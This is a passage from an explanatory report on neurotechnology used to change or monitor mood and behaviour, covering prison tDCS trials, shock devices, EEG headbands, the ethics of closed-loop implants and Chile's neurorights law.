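The ruling came from a county court, so courts elsewhere did not have to follow it. It also left detained patients free to consent to accepted brain surgery. The judges put great weight on the permanent destruction of tissue by surgery, whereas a doctor can switch off a modern implanted stimulator. Better trials would also give patients more evidence to consider. But the argument about voluntariness would hardly change, because a detained patient who wants to go home has the same reason to agree to an implant as to an operation.

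A national commission on the protection of research subjects didn't go as far as the Michigan court. Its recommendations, set out in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), were that doctors should use psychosurgery only for the health needs of the individual patient and under strict controls, with extra safeguards for prisoners, children and people in mental institutions. This would rule out operating on people to keep a ward quiet, provided that reviewers could identify the doctors' real purpose.

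California gave patients a right to refuse psychosurgery, and the head of a hospital could not override their refusal. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Aden v. Younger*, patients who wanted the operation had to give written, witnessed consent, which they could withdraw at any time.

### Skin shocks at the Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, still gives residents painful electric shocks to change their behaviour. It serves children and adults with developmental disabilities, behavioural problems or emotional problems. Some residents wear electrodes on their skin, and staff can trigger a shock when one of them does something the treatment plan aims to stop, such as hitting themselves or attacking someone.

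The arrangement has all the parts of a control loop. Staff watch the resident and judge the behaviour, the treatment plan sets the target, and the shock is the action. The device itself contains no AI and doesn't measure or directly stimulate the brain.

Electroshock devices are already used to manage people, though on a small scale. *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives the FDA's 2024 estimate that around 50 people at one facility had treatment plans that included or allowed shocks. The FDA knew of no other facility in the country that used the devices. It also noted that many of the patients have disabilities that make it hard for them to speak about their treatment or make their own decisions.

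Officials at the centre say they use shocks only on people for whom other treatments have failed. Severe self-injury can cause lasting damage, so stopping it is often in the resident's interest as well as the staff's. However, Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has cited burns, tissue damage, depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and a worsening of the original symptoms. Even if the benefits outweigh the harms, a resident who cannot take the device off or complain about it has no practical way to withdraw from the treatment.

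The FDA has been trying to ban the practice since 2016, when it first proposed a ban. It issued a final ban in March 2020, having concluded that no change to the labelling could make the risk acceptable. That August, the FDA's *Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020) announced that the ban was suspended for people already using the devices who needed a doctor to plan their transition off them.

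In July 2021 a federal appeals court struck down the entire ban, ruling two to one that the FDA had exceeded its authority, as Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021) reports. The majority held that the agency could not ban a device for one use while leaving it legal for others, because that would interfere with the practice of medicine. Congress later changed the law to allow such bans, and the FDA proposed a new one in March 2024.

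The agency expected to issue its decision by the end of May 2026. JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out* reports that the agency missed that date and that the centre was still using shocks.

Under the court's 2021 reading of the law, the FDA could not have stopped function creep in any device, at this centre or elsewhere, by banning only the new use.

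### Weak currents in prisons

In 2016, researchers in Spain began testing whether a weak current through the scalp could make violent prisoners less aggressive. They used transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), the same basic technique that Jog and colleagues tried for depression. They reasoned that low activity in the front of the brain might contribute to aggression, and that the current could increase that activity.

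*Bilateral prefrontal cortex anodal tDCS effects on self-reported aggressiveness* (Molero-Chamizo, Martín Riquel and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 41 unpaid male volunteers from prisons in Córdoba and Huelva. Fifteen were serving sentences for murder and the rest for other violent crimes. Twenty-one had real stimulation, at 1.5 mA for 15 minutes a day on three consecutive days. The other 20 had a sham version in which the current rose and faded within seconds, enough to make the skin tingle. The trial was single-blind, so the prisoners didn't know which version they were getting, but the researchers may have.

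The study measured outcomes with a questionnaire on which the men rated how well statements about physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility described them. They filled it in before the first session and straight after the third. With real stimulation, scores for physical aggression, verbal aggression and anger fell in both groups of prisoners, while hostility scores fell only among the murderers. Scores in the sham condition did not show the same pattern.

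These results are weaker than they sound. Among the non-murderers, the men who received real stimulation finished with lower scores than the sham group only on verbal aggression. The non-murderers assigned to sham had also started with lower anger scores, so they had less room to improve. And the questionnaire measures lasting traits, which are unlikely to change much in three days. The men may instead have changed how they answered it. One of the Michigan witnesses had warned that confined patients tend to tell doctors what they think the doctors want to hear. The sham group should have felt the same temptation, which partly guards against this problem. But the trial did not measure whether anyone behaved less violently.

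A second phase was due to start in March 2019. The day after New Scientist reported on it, Spain's interior ministry told journalists that it was suspending the experiment (Prison Insider, *Spain: brain zap prison experiment suspended*). The ministry called this a precaution and asked its prison health office to investigate. It also stressed that the previous government had given the permission (Davies and Rodriguez, 2019, *Spain halts electric shock experiment on violent prisoners*).

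Andrés Molero, one of the researchers, defended the work by saying that the prisoners were volunteers, the method was non-invasive and the aim was to understand aggression, not to treat it. But the published paper calls the technique a promising tool for reducing aggression. A prison could easily move from studying aggression to managing it, because the equipment and the prisoners would be the same.

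Zohny and Douglas (2019), in *The Ethics of Gently Electrifying Prisoners' Brains*, write that such experiments remind people of past abuses of neuroscience in criminal justice, even when the current is barely noticeable. That may help explain why a news story had more effect than any formal review. Fanega, in *Prison Research*, notes that no ethics committee had questioned the research.

Later trials have had mixed results. *Transcranial direct current stimulation targeting the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces reactive aggression* (Sergiou et al., 2021) reports the most encouraging, a double-blind Dutch trial of 50 men in forensic care who had problems with drugs or alcohol. It targeted a different brain area from the Spanish trial, with 20 minutes of stimulation twice a day for five days, and measured aggression with a computer game as well as questionnaires. After real stimulation,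 the men made fewer aggressive choices in the game and reported less aggression in response to provocation. Their general empathy did not change. This is better evidence than the Spanish trial, though choices in a game are still quite different from physical violence in prison.

Another experiment had an effect that a prison might not want. *Prefrontal tDCS modulates risk-taking in male violent offenders* found that stimulation led offenders to take more risks in a laboratory task. The offenders had been unusually cautious beforehand, so the change improved their results. But it shows that a current meant to calm people could also affect how they make other decisions.

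*Targeting aggression with prefrontal high-definition transcranial direct current stimulation* (Lasogga, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 41 healthy men chose how severely to punish an opponent in a game. One session of real stimulation did not reduce aggression overall, but it made the men's punishments depend less on how strongly the opponent had provoked them.

The best overall estimate comes from *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Denson, Choy and colleagues, 2025), which combined 25 sham-controlled experiments, including the Spanish and Dutch trials. The average effect on anger and aggression was −0.03 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The margin of error ran from a modest reduction of 0.30 to a slight increase of 0.24. None of the experiments had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect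 reliably.

Denson and colleagues did find reductions in some subgroups of experiments, such as those that stimulated the same general area as the Spanish trial with smaller electrodes. Those findings depend partly on the Spanish trial, so they can't confirm its result. A larger trial might still show that the method helps some people. For now, a prison service that introduced it to reduce violence would be relying on a treatment with no detectable average effect.

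Magnetic stimulation has had even less use with offenders. The 2026 paper *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* describes its forensic use as limited and calls for more research before clinicians rely on either technique.

### Brain-wave tests by Indian police

Police in India have used a test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS) since the 2000s, according to Inside BCI. A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that they lived through the events. The police can use the result to decide whom to pursue, which gives the state power over suspects even though the test does not try to change how they feel.

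In 2008 The New York Times reported that a judge in Pune had cited a BEOS result in convicting a woman of murder.

In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing someone to take a lie-detector test, a "truth serum" interview or a brain-wave test closely related to BEOS violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. The results alone are also inadmissible as evidence. Police may still test people who consent before a magistrate, and Inside BCI notes that some suspects request BEOS, hoping to clear their names.

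The court thus accepted a kind of consent that the Michigan judges would probably have distrusted. A magistrate can make sure that the police have not beaten or threatened a suspect into agreeing, but will find it much harder to remove the fear that refusing will look like guilt. However, a scalp recording does no physical harm, and a complete ban would take away an option that some suspects want.

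The test's reliability matters more, because an unreliable test may produce evidence against an innocent person who volunteers. The EEG lie detector discussed earlier was right in only two-thirds of sessions with new people. BEOS tests for something different, so that figure does not measure its accuracy, but it is a reason to demand independent testing before anyone's liberty depends on the result. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General recommended that states prohibit all compulsory use of neurotechnology in their justice systems.

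### Headbands in a Chinese school

The evidence on schools and workplaces is weaker, because much of it comes from journalists and companies. The best-known case is a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, which The Wall Street Journal filmed in 2019. Pupils wore EEG headbands made by BrainCo. A light on the front changed colour according to how attentive the software judged the child to be. The teacher could follow the scores on a screen, and parents could also see the results. One pupil told the newspaper that his parents punished him for low scores.

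The arrangement closely resembled the imaginary classroom that the EDPS later described. If the pupil's account is right, the headbands were already influencing behaviour because children wanted to stay out of trouble, and they could do so whether or not the scores were accurate. The school suspended their use the same year, after an outcry in China.

BrainCo presented the product as a way to train attention, but in the classroom the school chose the target and the child had to perform in front of a teacher.

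### Helmets for workers and monitors for drivers

In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies were putting EEG sensors in the caps and helmets of production workers, train drivers and others. Managers at Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric reportedly used the readings to adjust the pace of work. The power company State Grid Zhejiang linked its programme to an increase in profits of about two billion yuan.

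That last figure is a company's claim, and it is doubtful because a power company's profits depend on prices, demand and investment. Without a comparison group, no one can isolate the effect of the helmets. The report is better evidence that companies tried the technology than that the technology could read workers' emotions.

Fatigue monitoring has a firmer basis because drowsiness is easier to detect than emotion and a sleeping lorry driver can kill people. SmartCap's headband, described earlier, is the main EEG product for this purpose. The legal scholar Nita Farahany wrote in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) that more than 5,000 companies used the technology. That number is best treated as a vendor's claim, and it does not show how many drivers wear the headband regularly or what their employers do with the scores.

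By 2026, the most widespread systems for detecting tired drivers used cameras or steering patterns rather than brain measurements. EU law has required drowsiness and attention warnings in all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers must design the systems so that third parties cannot get the data and the car deletes it immediately after processing. This shows that a system can warn drivers and prevent crashes without giving employers a record for managing them, although some employers fit their own cameras to monitor drivers.

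It is much less clear how common EEG monitoring was in schools and workplaces in 2025 and 2026. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) summarises a UN report as finding that neurotechnology devices "are now entering, or may enter" workplaces, schools and public services, which does not separate current use from prediction. The press reports from 2018 and 2019 show that some institutions were willing to try such devices, but they are too old to show whether the practice has since spread.

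### What limited these uses

The cases differ in how they began, how good the evidence is and what stood in their way:

| Case | How it began | Evidence | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned brain surgery in Michigan | Experimental treatment for aggression | Established | Publicity, loss of funding, then a court ruling |
| Shocks at the Judge Rotenberg Center | Behaviour control, offered as treatment | Established | Confined to one facility; no final ban by the FDA's May 2026 deadline |
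| Electrical stimulation in Spanish prisons | Research on aggression, using a technique also tested for depression | Trial established; suspension reported by the press | Publicity, then a government suspension |
| BEOS in India | Police investigation | Reported by the press; Supreme Court ruling established | Compulsory testing unlawful; voluntary testing continues |
| Headbands in Jinhua | Attention training | Reported by the press | Public outcry |
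| Helmets in Chinese companies | Monitoring workers | Reported by the press, with company claims | Unclear |
| SmartCap headbands | Preventing fatigue at work | Product established; scale claimed | Depends on the employer and local law |

Only some of these are cases of function creep. Psychosurgery and tDCS were both used as treatments before researchers applied them to aggression in detained people. BEOS and the workers' helmets use EEG, which also came from medicine, but they were new products built for the police and employers. The shock devices at the Judge Rotenberg Center were meant to control behaviour from the start. An institution that wants to manage people can often buy a device made for that purpose instead of adapting a medical one.

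Publicity curbed these uses faster than regulation did. News stories helped to stop the operation in Michigan, the second Spanish trial and the headbands in Jinhua, while the FDA has spent ten years trying to regulate a device that one facility uses. Proof that a device did not work mattered much less. Spain, for example, suspended its experiment six years before Denson and colleagues published their analysis.

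Relying on publicity works only if a journalist finds out in time and the story shocks the public. A slightly stricter fatigue score in a haulage company's software probably won't shock the public the way electrodes in a prisoner's brain will, even if it affects far more people.

None of these cases combined AI with stimulation. The devices that acted on people's bodies in Massachusetts and Spain had no AI to interpret brain signals, and the headbands and helmets that did interpret them could not stimulate the wearer. Delgado's experiment joined detection and stimulation in an automatic loop, but in a chimpanzee and without AI. Published records cannot rule out that an institution secretly combined detection, stimulation and AI. It would still have needed a reliable signal for mood and a way to change it, which doctors working openly with willing patients are only beginning to find.

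## When, if ever, is it justified to change someone's mood by device?

Changing someone's mood by device is easiest to justify when the person wants the change, understands it and can reverse it. Even then, a doctor may have good reasons to refuse. Philosophers disagree much more about changing people's moods to benefit others, especially about whether a state may offer or impose such a device to prevent crime.

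### When a patient asks for more than relief

Another patient made a request like that of the German man who wanted a happier setting on his stimulator. *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) discusses a young woman who received DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder. At one setting her compulsions were no better, but she suddenly felt very happy and asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave it there. He switched the device off, telling her that his job was to rid her of her complaints and not to make her happy.

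Respect for autonomy is the obvious argument for granting her wish, since it was her mood and she seemed to understand the choice. The doctors who wrote about the German case answered that patients don't calibrate their own heart pacemakers either. In Nautilus, the science writer Lone Frank replies that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, whereas everyone is an expert on their own disposition. Frank is right that patients know how a setting feels, but a setting can also affect their judgement, as it did in some of the Parkinson's patients who became manic.

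Schermer replies that autonomy protects patients from treatment they don't want, but doesn't oblige doctors to provide whatever patients ask for. Doctors are responsible for the patient's interests and for using scarce skills fairly. This argument works well against a healthy person's request for brain surgery, but is less convincing for Denys's patient, who already had the electrodes and only wanted Denys to leave a setting alone.

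It is also unclear whether the extra happiness would have made her life better. Schermer uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Nozick thought most people would refuse to connect to it for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. Similarly, the woman's compulsions might still have kept her from work and friendships, however cheerful she felt. Schermer concludes that switching the device off was probably justified, but concedes that a patient who knows where her good mood comes from could reasonably prefer it. If every other treatment has failed, such a patient may be miserable without the device, and refusing her then starts to look paternalistic.

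### Who should hold the control?

Many patients don't want to control their own stimulator. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, interviewed people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again three and six months after it. They expected patients to want more control once they had the device. Instead, the 52 participants' ratings of how much control they wanted fell, while their sense of control over their lives rose. The researchers also coded the reasons given by the 39 people with complete interviews:

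| What participants wanted | Before surgery | 3 months after | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control of the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control beyond on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because people often gave conflicting reasons. Merner and colleagues also describe a 2016 study of 15 people with DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Most of them did not want sole or primary control.

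These patients were leaving the settings to clinicians they trusted, who wanted the same result as they did. Their answers are weak evidence of whether they would have accepted an employer or a probation officer in that role. One participant in the Parkinson's study objected to "someone else having a remote telling me what to do".

It would be sensible for the clinician to set safe limits and for the patient to choose settings within them and be able to switch the device off. The American woman who spent whole days stimulating herself shows why the limits are needed. *Beyond the Numbers*, on DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, recommends letting family and friends attend programming sessions, because they may see things the patient misses. They might well be the first to notice mania. But relatives may have their own reasons for preferring a quieter spouse or child, so the clinician should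 treat what they say as evidence, not as instructions.

### Do patients still feel like themselves?

Most of what researchers know about how users experience clinical neurotechnology comes from interviews. Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, reviewed 36 such studies. Users reported improved symptoms in 23 of them and negative effects on their experience, such as feeling estranged from themselves, in 16. Autonomy came up in 20 studies. Many users felt freer, but others felt dependent on the technology and their doctors. One person considered deep brain stimulation part of who they were, while another said, "I hate it! I wish I could pull it out!"

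Those are numbers of studies, not patients, so they can't show how common each experience is. Nineteen of the studies included people with Parkinson's disease and only four included people with depression. None followed anyone for more than a year.

*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* draws on interviews with six patients and five caregivers before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness, but still far from the person they wanted to be. A 2025 review, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, describes changes in personality or identity after deep brain stimulation as uncommon and typically mild and temporary.

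This evidence doesn't show that stimulation routinely turns people into someone else. But nearly all of it comes from patients who chose treatment for their own illness and could ask their doctors to adjust the settings. Someone who couldn't ask for adjustments might experience the same change differently.

There is even less evidence about devices that interpret brain signals. *Embodiment and Estrangement* describes interviews with six people who tried an implant that advised them about their epilepsy. One felt more in control and did more of what they wanted. Another said the device made them feel they had no control, although it didn't stimulate the brain.

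### The case for serving someone else's goal

Preventing serious harm is the most common reason for overriding someone's wishes about their own mind. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, a leading defender of rights over the mind, accepts that compulsory psychiatric treatment is sometimes necessary, for instance when a patient is suicidal. If he is right, a complete ban on using electrical stimulation to change someone's mood without consent would be hard to defend unless stimulation is worse than the drugs psychiatrists already use.

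Using devices to prevent crime is more controversial. Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation*, consider a hypothetical implant that would detect and suppress sexual arousal in a man convicted of a sexual offence. They compare it with chemical castration, a drug treatment that some jurisdictions already use. The drugs act around the clock and have side effects, whereas the implant would act only when it detected arousal. This advantage is real but limited, because unless the implant could also tell what had aroused him, it would suppress his desire for a consenting partner as well.

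Whether such a device would reduce the man's autonomy depends on what autonomy means. A device used on the state's behalf almost certainly reduces autonomy in the sense of freedom from interference by others. But Ligthart and colleagues argue that it could increase autonomy in the sense of control over one's own life. A man who keeps failing to resist an urge he regrets might become able to live in the community as he wants to.

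Prison also affects people's minds in ways few would choose. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argued in 2014 that committing a crime might make someone morally liable to certain medical interventions, just as it makes them liable to imprisonment. On this view, anyone who accepts that a state may imprison offenders has to explain why it may never intervene in their bodies or brains. Douglas later co-edited *Treatment for Crime* (2018), a collection of essays on both sides. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* goes further, arguing that offenders have a moral right to be offered such interventions. If a safe and effective device existed, withholding it could mean extra years in prison for someone who would gladly have used it.

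One reply is that being liable to one penalty doesn't make a person liable to every other. A state that is allowed to imprison a thief for a year is not allowed to flog him instead, even if flogging would cause him less suffering overall. And if prison damages people's minds, that is a reason to improve prisons. The comparison still has some force, because opponents must explain why changing someone's mood is worse than locking them up.

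### When an offer becomes a threat

A parole board might offer an offender release in exchange for wearing an implant, rather than require one. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg doubts that such a bargain always invalidates consent. The offender can still serve the original sentence, so the offer only adds an option. Patients also give valid consent under terrible pressure in ordinary medicine, such as when the alternative to surgery is death.

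The comparison with surgery overlooks an important difference, because nobody imposes a tumour on a patient, whereas the state controls both the hardship and the way out of it.

Much therefore depends on what would have happened without the offer. Suppose prisoners serving a certain sentence normally get parole after six years, and the board offers release after four to those who accept an implant. This adds to their choices. Now suppose that, once the implants are common, the board starts to hold prisoners who refuse one for eight years. The board can describe its policy in the same words as before, but those prisoners are now two years worse off than if the implant had never existed. The offer has become a threat, and this could happen through many separate parole decisions without anyone deciding to change the policy.

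Ligthart and colleagues point out that even without a formal bargain, an offender may accept a device because he knows that doing so will make him look less dangerous. The Michigan court had the same worry about John Doe, who wanted to show that he was cooperative.

### Mental integrity and respect

Opponents of these interventions often appeal to mental integrity, the idea that people have a claim against interference with their minds much like their claim against interference with their bodies. A related idea, cognitive liberty, is that people should control their own thinking and states of awareness. Bublitz and the legal scholar Reinhard Merkel defended a right to mental self-determination in 2014. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) write in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* that this right would protect people from severe interference by the state and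 third parties.

People who accept a right against mental interference can still disagree about whether offenders must always consent to such interference. Douglas, who questions that requirement, defends the right in *Protecting Minds* (2026). The disagreement is about how strong the right is, and whether people can lose some of its protection by doing wrong.

Some writers want absolute protection. Muñoz (2024), in *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough*, accepts that recording a bus driver's fatigue with an EEG headset could be useful, but argues that no common interest could justify searching the same data for the driver's politics or religion. This distinction is harder to apply to moods than to beliefs, because an employer could say that a driver's anger is a safety matter, like fatigue.

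Another objection is that adjusting an offender's brain until he behaves may insult him by treating him as a faulty machine, whereas arguing with him, or even punishing him, can still treat him as a person who understands reasons. Defenders can answer that people who take antidepressants don't insult themselves, and that helping a man to control an urge he hates may show confidence in him.

The case for changing someone's mood by device depends on that person having asked for help. It fails when someone else wants to remove a mood that the person has good reason to feel. If guards are beating a prisoner, a device that calms him may also stop him complaining, and the beatings can go on. An employee whose device keeps her cheerful may likewise put up with an unsafe workplace. People often recognise that something is wrong because they feel angry or afraid, and whoever removes the feeling may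 be responsible for the wrong.

### Is a current in the brain worse than persuasion?

Bublitz and Merkel distinguish direct interventions, which act on the brain physically, from indirect ones, which reach people through their senses. They think the law should be much stricter about direct interventions, because a person can usually think about an argument and reject it but can't reject an electric current in the same way.

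The usual objection is that how a mood is changed matters less than the effect. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that people should treat internal and external ways of changing a mind alike unless they differ in a morally relevant way. Some sensory influences are very hard to resist, while some brain stimulation, as in the prison trials, has no detectable effect on average.

In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas argues that the right against mental interference covers some actions that change a person's mental states through processes that do not respond to the reasons for and against the change. Brain stimulation without consent is the clearest example. Some psychological techniques also count, including subliminal images and loot boxes, which are randomised rewards in computer games that condition players to keep playing.

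This seems closer to the truth than a strict division between brain and senses, and it explains why a good argument differs from a hidden image even though both arrive through the eyes. But it doesn't separate stimulation from medication, because an antidepressant also acts physically on the brain. Forcing someone to take a tablet needs as much justification as forcing them to undergo stimulation.

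It also fails to cover everything that is wrong with regulatory use. In the invented call centre, workers who faked cheerfulness to save £50 were acting for a good reason, and nobody had bypassed their judgement. If the scheme was wrong, it was because the employer had too much power over them or had no right to demand cheerfulness.

Changes to a person's surroundings raise the same question of power. Brighter office lighting may lift people's moods without their thinking about it, but they can see the lights, complain about them and go home. When judging any method, it is probably more useful to ask whether people can notice it, resist it and leave than whether it acts directly on the brain.

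### What a closed loop adds

A closed-loop device can act before its user has any chance to object. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* gives the example of a woman with a closed-loop implant for depression who goes to a close friend's funeral. The device classifies her grief as worsening depression and counteracts it. She realises that she isn't really sad and that she has said and done something inappropriate, and other people find her insensitive. Nobody intended this, and although she had consented to the treatment, she had wanted it to relieve her illness and not her grief.

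A pause button would help a patient who remembered to press it beforehand. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, some researchers suggest that patients should be able to reject an upcoming change in stimulation. This might suit slow adjustments but would be much less practical for a device that has to respond within seconds. Tesink and colleagues warn that waiting for a doctor's approval could be harmful in an emergency.

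A device that learns may also go beyond what the patient agreed to, even if she agreed to let it adapt. Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient whose implant is supposed to stabilise her mood much as her earlier antidepressants did. After several months, the software starts to stimulate her brain's reward circuitry instead. This prevents a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and impulsive. They compare this to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and performs a second, non-urgent procedure during the operation.

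The patient in this example could have had more protection. The software could stimulate her reward circuitry only if the electrodes could reach it and nobody had ruled out that kind of stimulation. Doctors could set firm limits in advance and still let the device act quickly within them. Sarah's implant, which followed a fixed rule, could not have developed a new strategy.

Tesink and colleagues also ask whether the device could violate the patient's rights. They assume for the sake of argument that a sophisticated device can be a minimal moral agent. If it remains separate from the patient, it might then infringe her rights as another person could. If it becomes part of her own agency, its effects might be no more of an infringement than an unwanted memory. This question matters less for regulatory use, because an employer or parole board that chose the target can be held responsible however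 closely the device and the wearer have merged.

The harder problem is that stimulation may change the person who has to judge it. Schermer, following Bublitz and Merkel among others, holds that a changed outlook can still be a person's own if they understand how it came about and approve of it afterwards. In other work, Merkel and colleagues required approval before the change. Schermer thinks it would be reassuring to have approval both before and after, or to ask the patient with the device on and with it off.

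Mood can bias a person's judgement both before and after the device changes it, since severe depression can make every option look hopeless and euphoria can make every option look attractive. Approval afterwards is a particularly weak test when someone else has chosen the target mood, because a device that makes people content may also make them approve of it. A parole board could then point to satisfied wearers as proof that it had treated them well. In such cases, approval given beforehand and without pressure should therefore count for more.

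Relying on a closed-loop device can also make someone vulnerable in a new way. Ligthart and colleagues imagine that the man with the arousal implant lives lawfully for four years, until the device fails and he touches a child. Even if the failure only returned him to his earlier level of self-control, he might be worse off than before, because he had come to rely on the device and couldn't predict how his own mind would behave without it. A state that persuaded him to depend on the implant would bear some responsibility for that.

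### What clinical studies discuss

Researchers who test closed-loop devices have published little about these questions. Haag, Starke and colleagues, in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025), reviewed 66 clinical studies and found one with a dedicated assessment of ethics. None explicitly discussed cognitive liberty or mental integrity, and none evaluated effects on patients' core identity. Most reported obtaining consent, but only five looked at how patients made the decision or whether they were capable of making it. One of the five excluded some participants because of doubts about their capacity to consent, and another described ten months of discussion before surgery.

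The purpose of the devices partly explains the gap. Nearly all the studies concerned epilepsy, tremor or Parkinson's disease, and only one included people with depression. Researchers testing seizure control have less reason to examine whether a patient's happiness is authentic. They may also have discussed ethics with patients or review boards without reporting it in the published paper.

Devices for movement and seizures can also affect mood. Thirty-eight of the studies cited the failure of other treatments as a reason for trying a closed-loop device, and patients with few alternatives may agree to more than they otherwise would. Only 15 of the studies measured quality of life after treatment, so many could not show whether patients with fewer symptoms also had better lives.

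### Where the two sides agree

Douglas and Bublitz both think that people have a right to protection from interference with their minds, and that valid consent matters greatly. Neither objects to a competent adult using a device to treat their own depression, if that person understands the risks and can stop. Both can also accept some compulsory treatment to save a patient's life.

They disagree about whether a crime weakens a person's claim to be left alone, whether consent can be valid when the reward is release from prison, and whether acting directly on the brain is worse in itself. A safer and more effective device wouldn't settle these questions, but it would make the arguments for allowing its use more tempting.

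Those arguments give very little support to employers, schools or insurers. An employee has committed no crime that might weaken their rights, and isn't being offered an alternative to a deserved punishment. Preventing harm might justify keeping an exhausted driver off the road, but an employer can do that by giving the driver a rest.

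## What has Chile's neurorights law changed?

The one clear result of Chile's neurorights law so far is that a court ordered a company to delete one man's brain recordings. The law has not put consumer headsets under a regulator, and Congress has not yet passed the detailed rules that should have followed.

People often use "Chile's neurorights law" for three things. The first is Law 21.383, a constitutional amendment from October 2021. The second is the Supreme Court's August 2023 ruling in *Girardi v. Emotiv*, which applied that amendment. The third is a bill, Boletín 13.828-19, which contains the detailed rules and has been in Congress since October 2020.

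### What the amendment protects

Five senators, including Guido Girardi, proposed the amendment. In their motion, reproduced in Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), they raised a worry close to function creep. They noted that neurotechnology already helped deaf people and people with Parkinson's disease, but that the same tools gave access to mental information and so made outside manipulation possible. They thought this threatened the basis of law, because courts hold people responsible on the assumption that they act freely, and that assumption would fail if a device could make someone act without involving their will. They also feared "digital authoritarianism" and a society divided between people with enhanced brains and everyone else.

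The senators had little evidence for these fears. They cited a demonstration that August in which Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, recorded a pig's neurons as it ran around its pen, and Musk's stated aim of storing memories outside the body. Recording a pig's brain is far from controlling a person's will, so the senators were mostly acting on a prediction.

The motion drew on five new human rights proposed by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste of Columbia University and his colleagues: mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will and self-determination, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. None of the five appears by name in the final text. Huerta Miranda and Castaño Bedoya note in *Neuroderechos en Chile, entendido como el derecho a seguir siendo humanos* that Congress replaced almost all of the original wording. Belisario, Villavicencio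 Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) attribute this in *Neuroderechos en Chile* to the difficulty of defining terms such as "mind" and "thoughts".

Congress added two sentences to an article that already protected life and physical and mental integrity. One requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect their life and physical and mental integrity. The other requires lawmakers to set conditions and limits for using technology on people, and to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

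Lawyers disagree about how much the law added. Amunátegui Perelló (2025), in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos*, finds two rights in the text, to the privacy of neural data and to cognitive liberty. He takes cognitive liberty to protect the neural activity on which consciousness depends, whereas the older freedom of conscience protects beliefs. Belisario and colleagues find no new right, arguing that Chilean law already protected mental integrity, privacy and sensitive personal data, and already required consent to medical care and research.

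The Senate approved the final text by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved the amendment in general by 143 to none with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues take these votes as a sign that nobody debated the amendment properly. The draft constitution that Chileans voted on in September 2022 would have replaced the amendment, but voters rejected the draft.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

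Girardi, by then a former senator, brought the first case himself. He bought an Emotiv Insight, a wireless EEG headset, online, then created an account, accepted the terms and installed the software. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his brain recordings. Emotiv stored them in its cloud.

He then filed an action for constitutional protection, a procedure for people who believe someone is violating their basic rights. According to Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, he alleged that someone might identify him from the recordings, hack them, sell them, use them for surveillance, or reuse them for purposes he had not agreed to. He also complained that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed the account. He asked for the immediate deletion of his data, a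 new privacy policy, and a ban on selling the headset in Chile until Emotiv changed the policy.

It was reasonable to worry about reuse. Emotiv trained a brain foundation model on hospital patients' recordings and its own data.

Emotiv answered that Girardi had expressly consented, that users could withdraw their consent, and that he had shown no actual harm. It considered its research data anonymous and therefore outside Chile's data-protection law. It also pointed out that Insight was not a medical device. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues doubt the claim of anonymity, because Emotiv did not explain what would stop someone from linking the data back to a person.

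The health authority said it had never evaluated the headset and confirmed that Emotiv was selling it without all the relevant authorisations. The customs service reported that it could not find the certificate the headset needed.

On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that Emotiv had violated his rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy, both guaranteed by article 19 of the constitution. The amendment had expanded the clause on integrity. The court also applied a law on scientific research involving people, which requires more detailed consent than Chile's general data-protection law. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from his use of the headset. It also told the Institute of Public Health (ISP), which registers medicines and medical devices, and the customs service to make sure that the sale and use of the headset, and the handling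 of its data, complied with Chilean law.

Girardi won without proving that anyone had misused his recordings. That helps against function creep, because someone may find a harmful use for a recording years later, when the wearer has forgotten about it.

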